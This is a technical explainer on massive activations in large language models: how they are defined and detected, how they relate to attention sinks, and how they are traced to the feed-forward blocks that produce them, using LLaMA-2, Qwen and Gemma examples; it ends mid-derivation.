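# Massive activations on first and delimiter tokens in large language models

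## What massive activations are, and the background needed to study them

LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight language model Meta released in 2023, represents each token, or piece of text, as a list of 4,096 numbers, which each of its 32 layers updates. In the middle layers, a typical number has a magnitude of about 0.2, but on the first token of a text, entries 1415 and 2533 reach about 2,600 and 1,500. The same two entries also grow very large at the first period or line break. Their values barely change from one text to another.

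Mingjie Sun et al. (February 2024) named these numbers massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They deliberately defined the term loosely. A number qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. Of the roughly 40,000 numbers that LLaMA-2-7B holds for a short sentence after one layer, at most four are massive. In one measurement, the top four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. LLaMA-2-13B has massive activations only at the start of the text, in dimensions 2100 and 4743. Some in LLaMA-2-70B exceed 15,000.

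Massive activations are easy to confuse with "outlier features", which model compression researchers described in 2022. An outlier feature is a dimension that has large values across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value at one token. In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, the two occur in different dimensions.

### From text to prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). A lookup table turns each token into its first list of 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state is its list of numbers after a given layer, and each coordinate of the list is a feature dimension. The hidden states after a layer form a grid with a row per token and a column per feature dimension. A massive activation is a single cell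 of this grid, in the row of a spike token and the column of a spike dimension.

Layers do not overwrite the hidden state. Each one computes an update and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists until a layer deletes it. A very large value therefore needs to be written by only one layer to remain in the stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. The layer that creates them is called the step-up layer, and the layer that cancels them is called the step-down layer.

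Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each adds its output to the hidden state. Some papers number the blocks instead of the layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun et al., March 2026) counts 64 blocks in LLaMA-2-7B and places the step-up in activation size at block 4, which is the feed-forward block of layer 2.

Before a block reads a hidden state, the model rescales it. LLaMA-2 uses RMSNorm for this, a method that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm. For a hidden state $x$ with $d$ entries,

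$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2},$$

where $g_i$ is a learned gain for dimension $i$. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned constant at the end. Doubling every entry of $x$ leaves the result of RMSNorm unchanged, so a block sees the proportions of a hidden state and not its overall size.

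Those proportions are extreme for a spike token. If two entries are 2,600 and 1,500 and the other 4,094 are around 0.2, the root mean square is about 47, almost all of it due to the two large entries. Dividing by it reduces the large entries to about 55 and 32, and a typical entry to about 0.004. On an ordinary token, where no entry dominates, the same 0.2 would become close to 1. RMSNorm does not remove the massive activations from the residual stream, because it normalizes only the copy that a block reads. LLaMA-2 applies RMSNorm before every attention block, every feed-forward block and the final projection, according to *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024).

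Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. LLaMA-2-7B runs 32 attention heads side by side in each layer. A head multiplies every normalized hidden state by three weight matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for each token. In the formula of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), with a mask $M$ added,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

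The head takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of both vectors. The causal mask $M$ sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so a token's weights on itself and earlier tokens are positive and sum to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of the visible tokens' values. Because the weights must sum to one, the head has to distribute the full weight even when no earlier token is relevant. A token that receives a large share of the weight regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink.

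The feed-forward block treats each token separately. LLaMA-2 uses a gated version called SwiGLU, from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Two matrices each expand the normalized hidden state, typically to three or four times its length. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the third matrix returns the result to the original 4,096 dimensions. Because the block multiplies two projections of the same input, its output can grow with the square of that input, which a single matrix cannot do.

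Many models are designed for input that starts with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself. If it is always the BOS token, its hidden state is identical in every text, so a massive activation on it is trivially constant. The main experiments of Mingjie Sun et al. are more informative because they omitted the BOS token, so each text started with an ordinary word. The largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B still averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141.

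Adding a BOS token can also change which tokens carry massive activations. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found them on the first period in Mistral-7B, but putting a BOS token at the start moved them to that token. In LLaMA-2, they appear at the first position, whichever token fills it. This may be a result of its training. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA-2's developers added the BOS token before cutting the text into chunks, so the first position of a training example mostly held a random token.

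After the last layer, a final projection turns each hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how good those probabilities are over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model that always split its probability equally among $k$ tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of $k$. LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 32,000.

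### What it means for a token to act as a bias

In a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, the term $Wx$ depends on the input, while the bias term $b$ is the same for every input.

LLaMA-2 has hardly any place to store such constants. The printed module list in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) shows its query, key, value and output projections with the bias switched off. The SwiGLU formula has no bias either, and RMSNorm has a gain but no added constant. Elhage and colleagues note, however, that a network can do without explicit biases if one dimension of its input always equals one:

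$$Wx + b = \begin{bmatrix} W & b \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The constant has then moved out of the parameters and into the data that flows through the network.

A spike token could supply a constant in a similar way. Suppose its value vector $v$ is the same in every text, and a later token gives it attention weight $p$. The later token's attention output then contains the term $p\,v$. If $p$ is also steady, this term acts like $b$ without being a separate parameter, so it can be called an implicit bias term. The analogy is imperfect because every token carries its own constant in the construction of Elhage and colleagues, whereas massive activations sit on a few tokens and the others can reach them only through attention. Also, $p$ depends on the query, so a head can change the size of the term, unlike that of an ordinary bias.

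If massive activations only supply a constant, replacing them with their average should not affect the model's performance, while removing them should make it worse. Mingjie Sun et al. found that perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 when they substituted the averages, but the model collapsed when they set four of the activations to zero.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, has massive activations even though it uses standard LayerNorm, which includes a bias term. So missing bias terms can't be the only reason models develop massive activations. The constant that LayerNorm adds evidently doesn't replace whatever the spike tokens provide.

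### How researchers found them

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) made the first clear observation of massive activations in *All Bark and No Bite*. They investigated why cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two hidden states point in the same direction, was high for almost any two words. They traced this to one to five "rogue dimensions" in each of four models, including GPT-2. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for more than 99% of the expected similarity. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to periods and to the first position. From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

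Timkey and van Schijndel also concluded that these dimensions matter little to what the model does, since zeroing them in GPT-2's final layer hardly changed its predictions. The later collapse occurred when Mingjie Sun et al. zeroed the values in the layer where they first appear, before nearly all of the model's attention. By the final layer, the values have little left to influence. The two experiments also used different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the depth of the intervention probably explains most of the difference.

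In 2023 Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner found that the norm of GPT-2's first token (the length of its hidden state vector) grows much faster through the layers than that of any other token. The same year, another group separately found an abnormal normalization weight in LLaMA-2-13B and showed that removing it severely damaged the model's performance. The weight is in dimension 2100, one of the two spike dimensions that Mingjie Sun et al. later reported in that model.

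Xiao and colleagues wanted a model to process very long texts efficiently by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens in memory. LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' meaning could not explain the improvement. They named the phenomenon the attention sink and attributed it to softmax, whose weights must sum to one.

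A few months later, Mingjie Sun et al. connected these observations when they found that the tokens that attract the attention are the ones that carry massive activations. These include the first period in LLaMA-2-7B, which an earlier account based only on initial tokens did not cover.

Research has grown quickly since then. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the sinks alone. Shangwen Sun et al. could suppress either sinks or spikes without making language modeling worse, which challenges the idea that the two depend on each other. They attributed the overlap largely to where the model applies normalization. In October 2026, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that one entry in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations.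 A month later, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found them in common non-transformer architectures trained on simple supervised tasks.

### Who has to deal with them

People who compress models are the first to run into problems with massive activations. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, and a single huge value makes the scale coarser for all the rest. An evenly spaced 8-bit scale from −2,600 to 2,600 has steps of about 20, so an entry of 0.2 rounds to zero. Even 16-bit formats can fail. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes numerical instability in Google's Gemma-3 when users run or fine-tune it in float16. Engineers who prune weights or discard old tokens from memory risk removing a tiny part that the whole model depends on.

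Massive activations can mislead interpretability researchers. A similarity score may reflect only two dimensions out of thousands, and high attention to the first token may have nothing to do with the content of the text. Only people who train new models can try to prevent massive activations from forming.

All of them have to begin by locating the spikes, because the affected dimensions and tokens differ from model to model. They can then trace the spikes to the step-up layer and its weights, and test what the spikes do by setting those activations to zero or a fixed value. A designer needs to run this test and follow the effect into attention before judging what a model without massive activations would need in their place. Someone with a finished model can often stop sooner and protect the few tokens and dimensions involved.

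## How to find them and record which tokens carry them

Finding massive activations requires no training and no change to a model's weights. Mingjie Sun et al. took 100 passages of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, ran their models on them and inspected the hidden state after every layer. The same search works on any open-weight model:

1. Choose varied texts, some with periods, line breaks and dates and some without, and run each with and without the BOS token.
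2. After each layer, read the hidden state once the attention and feed-forward blocks have both added their outputs to it.
3. Rank the entries by absolute value and compute the median.
4. For each of the largest entries, note the layer, the token and its position, the dimension, and the value with its sign.
5. Check which dimensions and which kinds of token recur across the texts.

Large values also occur inside the blocks, but only those in hidden states count as massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded hidden states, block outputs and several other quantities in 24 recent models. The largest value was in a hidden state in 22 of them. It was in a feed-forward output in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and in the output of the final normalization in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. Even so, every entry that met the threshold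 for a massive activation was in a hidden state. A search of the normalized copy of the hidden state can miss massive activations, because the value of 2,600 in LLaMA-2-7B is only about 55 after RMSNorm (before the learned gain).

The search needs only the top entries and the median of each layer, so there is no need to store every activation. In LLaMA-2-7B, 100 passages of this length produce about 54 billion numbers across the 32 layers. For the spike token, the full ranking of entries is worth keeping, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) did, because it shows near ties between the leading dimensions. The sign matters to anyone who later wants to substitute an average value. In LLaMA-2-7B the two largest entries average 2,557 and −1,507, whereas in LLaMA-2-13B both are negative, at −1,278 and −788.

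A modest amount of text is enough to measure the peak. When Chen and colleagues repeated their scan of four models on random subsets of 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the peak was at most about 10% of its mean. The variety of the text matters more than the amount, since LLaMA-2-7B has four massive activations on a text with a period or line break and only two on a text without one.

The number format also affects the recorded values. Gemma 3's activations exceed the range of float16, so the model needs a format with a wider range. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has a wide range but few digits, so neighboring values just below 8,000 are 32 apart. Rounding to these values probably explains why the five largest entries that Chen and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-1.5B are all exactly 7,968. It can make an activation look more constant than it is.

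### Applying the threshold

An entry counts as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The table below applies this definition to the values that Mingjie Sun et al. published for one hidden state in each of three models, with the ratio to the median in brackets. Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its feed-forward weights run on each token.

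| Model | Median | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.2 | 2,622 (13,110) | 1,547 (7,735) | 802 (4,010) | 477.3 (2,387) | 156.9 (785) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.4 | 1,264 (3,160) | 781 (1,953) | 51.0 (128) | 50.5 (126) | 47.1 (118) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.3 | 7,100 (23,667) | 5,296 (17,653) | 1,014.5 (3,382) | 467.8 (1,559) | 302.8 (1,009) |

LLaMA-2-7B has four massive activations. Its fifth-largest activation is above 100 but doesn't qualify because it is only 785 times the median. LLaMA-2-13B has two, and its third-largest activation fails both the size and the ratio criteria. In Mixtral, all five of the largest activations qualify, though the fifth only narrowly does.

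Borderline cases are uncertain because the published medians are rounded to one decimal place. A median printed as 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the fifth ratio in LLaMA-2-7B could be anywhere from 628 to 1,046. For Mixtral's fifth entry, the range is 865 to 1,211. The threshold in the definition is "at least or around" 1,000, which is too loose to settle these cases. The clear massive activations exceed it by a wide margin even after allowing for rounding.

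Whether a model counts as having massive activations also depends on which median a researcher uses. Mingjie Sun et al. compare an entry with the median of the hidden state across all tokens. Chen and colleagues use the median of only the token that carries the peak. By their count, 20 of the 24 models have massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B does not, despite its peak of 7,968, because the median entry of that token is 13.9 and the ratio is only about 574. Using the median over all tokens might have changed this result. The other three models without massive activations, all from the Qwen3.5 family, have much smaller peaks, from 122 to 956.

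The count of 20 may be too high, because the values Chen and colleagues print for two of the passing models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, give ratios of only about 59 and 742. Either the qualifying entries are in layers the table omits, or the true count is 18. Massive activations are widespread in recent models with either count.

Parameter count does not reliably predict peak size. Qwen3-32B reaches 35,328, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size, reaches 1,512. The largest value in the survey, 696,320, is from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the test with a higher peak than several models that pass, so a record should give the magnitude and the median as well as the result.

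### At which layers they appear

Plotting the top few magnitudes against depth usually gives a curve with a sudden rise, a long plateau and a late fall. During the plateau, the layers add very little to the spike dimensions. Shangwen Sun et al. found that these contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations themselves. They located the rise and fall by comparing the residual stream with the output of each block. The fall occurs when a late block writes values of similar size and opposite sign. Converted from their block numbers to layers, the results are:

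| Model | Number of layers | Step-up layer | Step-down layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In LLaMA-2-70B the massive activations first appear after layer 9, and in Mistral-7B after layer 2. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, place the rise in Qwen3-4B at layer 7. They tracked the norm of each token's hidden state instead of its individual entries. This quickly finds the layer and token but cannot identify the dimensions. Layer numbering may start at zero or one, which matters when comparing records. Mao and colleagues count from zero, so their "block 1" of LLaMA-3.2-1B is its second layer.

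Shi and colleagues' conclusion that massive activations arise in a single layer across model families is too general. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, by Owen and colleagues, covers some models that others left out and describes gradual growth over many layers in Phi-2 and in Meta's older OPT family. In Falcon-2-11B, the magnitude rises in several separate steps. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, it drifts upward through the layers instead of reaching a plateau. Owen and colleagues suggest that this is because these models normalize each block's output as well as its input, but they did not test the idea. Gemma-7B differs in its last layer, where the magnitude spikes.

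OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed no massive activations with or without a BOS token. An earlier model in the series, OLMo-7B-0724, does have them.

Chen and colleagues also saw both kinds of curve. The curves for Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS jump and then level off, while those for Qwen3.5 and Gemma grow more smoothly and often peak late. They sorted the curves by eye, so the boundary between the two kinds is not exact. When growth is gradual, the "first" layer with massive activations is just the one where the curve crosses the threshold, so it is better to record the whole curve.

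### Which tokens carry them

In nearly every model with massive activations, the first token is a spike token. Mingjie Sun et al. sorted the models they examined into three groups by which other tokens are also spike tokens.

In LLaMA-2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT (a family from the company MosaicML), only the first token carries massive activations.

In LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version, massive activations appear on the first token and on the first period or line break, but not on later periods or line breaks in the same text.

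The largest group is LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2. Their spike tokens include the first token, delimiters such as periods, commas and line breaks, and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of". Numbers can be spike tokens only in certain contexts, such as dates and years. In a copyright notice containing the year 2024, LLaMA-2-70B had massive activations on the opening word and the token "2". In Mixtral, most of the spike tokens in a 4,096-token text are near the beginning.

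The first token carries massive activations because of its position, almost regardless of which token it is. Shangwen Sun et al. tested this by placing every token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In LLaMA-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens became spike tokens, meaning they carried massive activations. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share was between 98.4% and 99.9%, and the same tokens rarely became spike tokens later in the text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. The first token can also carry massive activations when the text is meaningless. Mao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2-1B five tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. In their main example, the first was the Czech word "stejně", and it was the only one with massive activations, which reach about 400 in this model.

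For delimiters, both identity and position matter. In LLaMA-2-7B, a period can carry a massive activation where most words would not, but only if no earlier period or line break already carries one. Testing a model only on single sentences would not reveal this dependence on earlier delimiters.

In some models, the spike tokens also include content words. Owen and colleagues give "polished", "mass" and "cold" as examples from Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. Three examples don't show how common this is, but they do show that a search limited to the first token and a fixed list of delimiters and weak words can miss spike tokens. It is safer to rank all the entries first and then look up their tokens.

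Spike dimensions are much more regular than spike tokens, since each model has a few that are the same on every spike token. In LLaMA-3-8B they are 788, 1384 and 4062, and in Mixtral they are 2070 and 3398. Because 2070 is also a spike dimension in Mistral-7B, Mingjie Sun et al. infer that Mixtral may have started from Mistral-7B's weights. Models trained from different random seeds generally end up with different spike dimensions, so a coincidence would be unlikely.

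A record made on a base model mostly applies to its chat version too. Mingjie Sun et al. found nearly the same values and positions after instruction tuning in the LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, but Mixtral no longer had massive activations on the line break. Chen and colleagues found that the peak barely changed in Qwen2.5-7B, from 13,248 to 13,312, but fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in Qwen2.5-32B, mainly because of changes in late layers.

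### With and without the BOS token

Adding a BOS token changes which tokens carry massive activations only in some models. Mingjie Sun et al. left it out of their main experiments but also tested three models with it. In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, the massive activations stayed at the same positions and in the same dimensions. In Mixtral, some of them moved to the BOS token.

Massive activations can form without a special starting token. Qwen3-4B has no such token, yet Shi and colleagues found massive activations on the first token across varied inputs.

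For the Gemma models, however, the BOS token makes a large difference. Owen and colleagues ran every model both ways. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the BOS token is present. The Gemma 3 models have them in both cases, but they are much smaller without it. The perplexities on WikiText help to interpret this:

| Model | Massive activations with BOS | Massive activations without BOS | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS |
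|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | yes | yes | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | yes | yes | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-7B | yes | no | 6.40 | 311 million |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | no | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | no | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | yes, smaller | 9.79 | 11.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | yes | yes, smaller | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | yes | yes, smaller | 5.49 | 14.35 |

Without the BOS token, the three models that lose their massive activations also predict text very badly. A search that omits the token would find no massive activations in Gemma-7B, but the model would barely be working. The table does not show that the missing activations cause the damage, because removing a token that was always present in training could harm the model in other ways. Either way, the main record should use the input format the model was trained on. A run without the BOS token can then check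 whether the massive activations depend on the BOS token itself or on the first position.

### Where detection goes wrong

The cutoff of 100 suits models with billions of parameters, but it misses the same pattern in smaller models, where the values are lower. McClendon and colleagues, who trained models with 51 to 380 million parameters, therefore use no cutoff. They find the layer with the highest ratio of maximum to median and take the largest entry of the dominant token there. They also identify the dominant token in each model instead of assuming it is the first, because in some of their training runs it is not.

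This method's drawback is that it always finds something, because every list of numbers has a largest entry. To check whether the top entries stand apart, McClendon and colleagues sort the token's entries by magnitude and find the largest ratio between neighbors, which they call isolation. An isolation near 1 means that the magnitudes decline smoothly, with no separate group at the top. In Pythia-410M, a model from the research group EleutherAI with public checkpoints from throughout its training, isolation began near 1 and reached about 17. The 51-million-parameter model never developed a clear gap. The search for a gap should cover only the leading entries, since two values near zero can also differ by a large factor.

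Another measure that does not depend on scale is the concentration that Shi and colleagues use to compare the first token with the rest:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}\right)^2$$

The sum of the fourth powers of a hidden state's entries, divided by the square of the sum of their squares, measures how concentrated the hidden state is in a few entries. This ratio equals 1 if a single entry is nonzero and $1/d$ if all $d$ entries have the same magnitude. For a token in LLaMA-2-7B with two entries of 2,600 and 1,500 and the others near 0.2, it is about 0.63, compared with a minimum of 0.0002. The ratio works equally well on a small model, but it doesn't measure how large the entries are.

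The ratio of maximum to median can also mislead, because the median changes too. In layer 5 of the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues saw the ratio climb steadily to about 400 over 40,000 training steps. The massive activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

The ratio of the largest activation to the median can also fall while the largest activation grows. Owen and colleagues trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model, one with extra bias vectors in its attention. The extra vectors raised the largest activation slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512, but they also raised the median from 0.8 to 3.1. The ratio fell from 1,770 to 488, so the largest activation no longer counted as massive by the strict definition, even though it had grown. Reporting the maximum and the median separately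 avoids both mistakes.

Finally, a search for massive activations can find outlier features instead, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Shangwen Sun et al., for example, credit the 2022 work on outlier features with first identifying massive activations. Mingjie Sun et al. tested whether the two coincide. Following the 2022 definition, they counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of which was a spike dimension.

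Part of this result follows from the definitions. Two spike tokens in a text of 4,096 make up 0.05% of the tokens, far short of the 6% required for an outlier feature, so massive activations alone could not make a dimension an outlier feature. The test also shows that the spike dimensions are not unusually large on ordinary tokens. The test covers only two models, neither of which has massive activations on many tokens, so the overlap could differ in a model like Mixtral.

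The quickest check is to plot one dimension's values across all tokens and see whether they have a few isolated peaks or are large along much of the text. Mingjie Sun et al. found that in MAE ViT-L, an image model with no massive activations, dimension 927 is large on every token.

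## How to trace them to the weights and tokens that produce them

Once a search has located the spikes, a researcher can work backward to the block that writes them by splitting the residual stream into its terms. If $f_j$ is the output of block $j$ and $h_0$ is the token's entry in the lookup table, the hidden state after block $n$ is

$$h_n = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n .$$

For one spike dimension on one spike token, every term is a single number. Plotting each term next to the running total shows which block causes the jump. In LLaMA-2-7B, the jump comes from $f_4$, the output of the feed-forward block in layer 2. A plot of hidden states after each layer would identify the layer but not the block.

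### The blocks that write and cancel the spike

Every step-up block that Shangwen Sun et al. list for their Llama and Qwen models is a feed-forward block. The step-down blocks vary more. In LLaMA-2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels the spike by itself. In LLaMA-2-13B, the last layer's attention block contributes, and in Qwen3-14B, the last layer's attention block is the only step-down block listed.

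Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, measured the jump in LLaMA-2-7B by the norm of the whole vector. The first token's norm averaged 3.49 just before the feed-forward block of layer 2 and 932 just after it. The second average is below the 2,600 of a typical text, possibly because it includes unusual opening tokens. In the corresponding block of Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues found extreme values one step earlier, in the products of the gate and up projections, before $W_{\text{down}}$ maps them back to the hidden state's dimensions. A full trace should therefore record both the input and the output of $W_{\text{down}}$.

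A step-down block cancels an entry of 2,600 by adding about −2,600. The block's input is normalized, so its output can't depend on the entry's original size. It adds nearly the same amount whenever its input has the proportions of a spike token. The cancellation therefore works only because the massive activations are nearly constant.

Wang and colleagues found the same cancellation in the weights. They approximated each layer by a matrix $L = I + R$, where $I$ passes the hidden state through unchanged and $R$ represents what the layer's two blocks add. If a layer removes a spike vector $x$, then $Lx \approx 0$, so $Rx \approx -x$. The spike vector must therefore be close to an eigenvector of $R$ (a vector that $R$ only rescales) with a negative eigenvalue. Layer 31 of LLaMA-2-7B has such an eigenvector. The approximation leaves out the division inside RMSNorm, so the eigenvalue is better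 evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

The same matrices also predict the spike vector's direction. For each layer, Wang and colleagues computed the direction in which its output can be largest, the leading left singular vector of $L$. In layers 2 and 31, this direction was within 6.05 and 2.93 degrees, respectively, of the average direction of the spike tokens. The angles were large in the layers between, which barely change the spike. Researchers can therefore find candidate step-up and step-down layers from the weights alone, but confirming them still requires running the model on text.

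Shi and colleagues saw massive activations return on the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, but they offer no mechanism for it.

### How a feed-forward block produces such large values

A feed-forward block first computes a long list of products, 11,008 of them in a model of LLaMA-2-7B's size. Each product can be called a unit. Unit $i$ has a row $a_i$ in $W_{\text{gate}}$, a row $b_i$ in $W_{\text{up}}$, and a weight $w_{ki}$ in $W_{\text{down}}$ that sets how much it adds to feature dimension $k$. For a normalized input $\bar{x}$, the output in dimension $k$ is

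$$y_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_i^{\top}\bar{x})\,(b_i^{\top}\bar{x}).$$

The exact function is $\mathrm{SiLU}(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$, which equals 4.97 at $t=5$ and −0.03 at $t=-5$. Shangwen Sun et al. ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA-2-7B and compared the list of gate values before and after SiLU. For spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks, the list kept nearly the same direction and length. Leaving SiLU out gives

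$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(a_i^{\top}\bar{x})(b_i^{\top}\bar{x}) = \bar{x}^{\top}U_k\,\bar{x}, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,a_i b_i^{\top}.$$

This is a quadratic form: every term multiplies two entries of the input. Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^{\top})$ does not change the result, and a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ with perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_j$. The output then splits into separate squares:

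$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j^{\top}\bar{x})^2 .$$

In the spike dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, while the other dimensions have no such outlier. Keeping only this eigenvalue, $\lambda$, and its eigenvector, $s$, gives $y_k \approx \lambda\,(s^{\top}\bar{x})^2$.

The last step needs the length of the input. If the learned gains of RMSNorm are counted as part of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, the squares of the entries of $\bar{x}$ always add up to $d$, so its length is $\sqrt{d}$. With $\theta$ as the angle between the input and $s$, the projection $s^{\top}\bar{x}$ equals $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and

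$$y_k \approx \lambda\,d\cos^2\theta .$$

The preprint prints $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ here, which drops the square from the line before.

Suppose $d = 4{,}096$ and $\lambda = 1$. An input with $\cos\theta = 0.8$ then produces about 2,621, and one with $\cos\theta = 0.05$ produces about 10, so making the cosine 16 times larger makes the output 256 times larger. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed direction, which gives an output of about 1. The preprint's version would give only 51 for the first input. The value of $\lambda$ is made up for this example, so the match between 2,621 and the real activation in LLaMA-2-7B is a coincidence.

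Shangwen Sun et al. call the block a directional quadratic amplifier, and $s$ can be called its trigger direction. They found that all the spike dimensions in a block have almost the same trigger direction, so the same input makes them grow together. Their sizes stay in the ratio of their eigenvalues because the shared factor $d\cos^2\theta$ cancels. Massive activations are rare because few tokens point close to $s$.

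In the formula, each spike takes the sign of its $\lambda$, because a square is never negative. The two largest spikes in LLaMA-2-7B have opposite signs, so their eigenvalues must too, and each sign is reversed in the step-down block. The formula also gives a spike for an input pointing exactly away from $s$, but the full block would not produce one, because the large positive gate values would become negative and SiLU would reduce them almost to zero.

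Wang and colleagues found the trigger direction with a different method. They fitted a linear approximation to the feed-forward block of layer 2 and took its right singular vectors, a complete set of perpendicular input directions. When they fed each vector through the real block, only the leading one produced a very large output. Just before the block, tokens in first position had a component of about 1.5 along this vector, and most of the same tokens in second position had a much smaller one. Given the average norm of 3.49, this component corresponds to a cosine of about 0.43, so the alignment in the illustration is probably stronger than in the real model.

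When they removed this component from the input, the large norms disappeared, so the direction is a cause of the spike and not only correlated with it. Mao and colleagues found that a single entry controls the spikes, which is consistent with this result if the trigger direction in their model lies mostly along one coordinate.

### The individual weights

Suppose one unit $i$ supplies nearly all of a spike. Then $S_k$ has only two nonzero eigenvalues,

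$$\frac{w_{ki}}{2}\left(a_i^{\top}b_i \pm \|a_i\|\,\|b_i\|\right).$$

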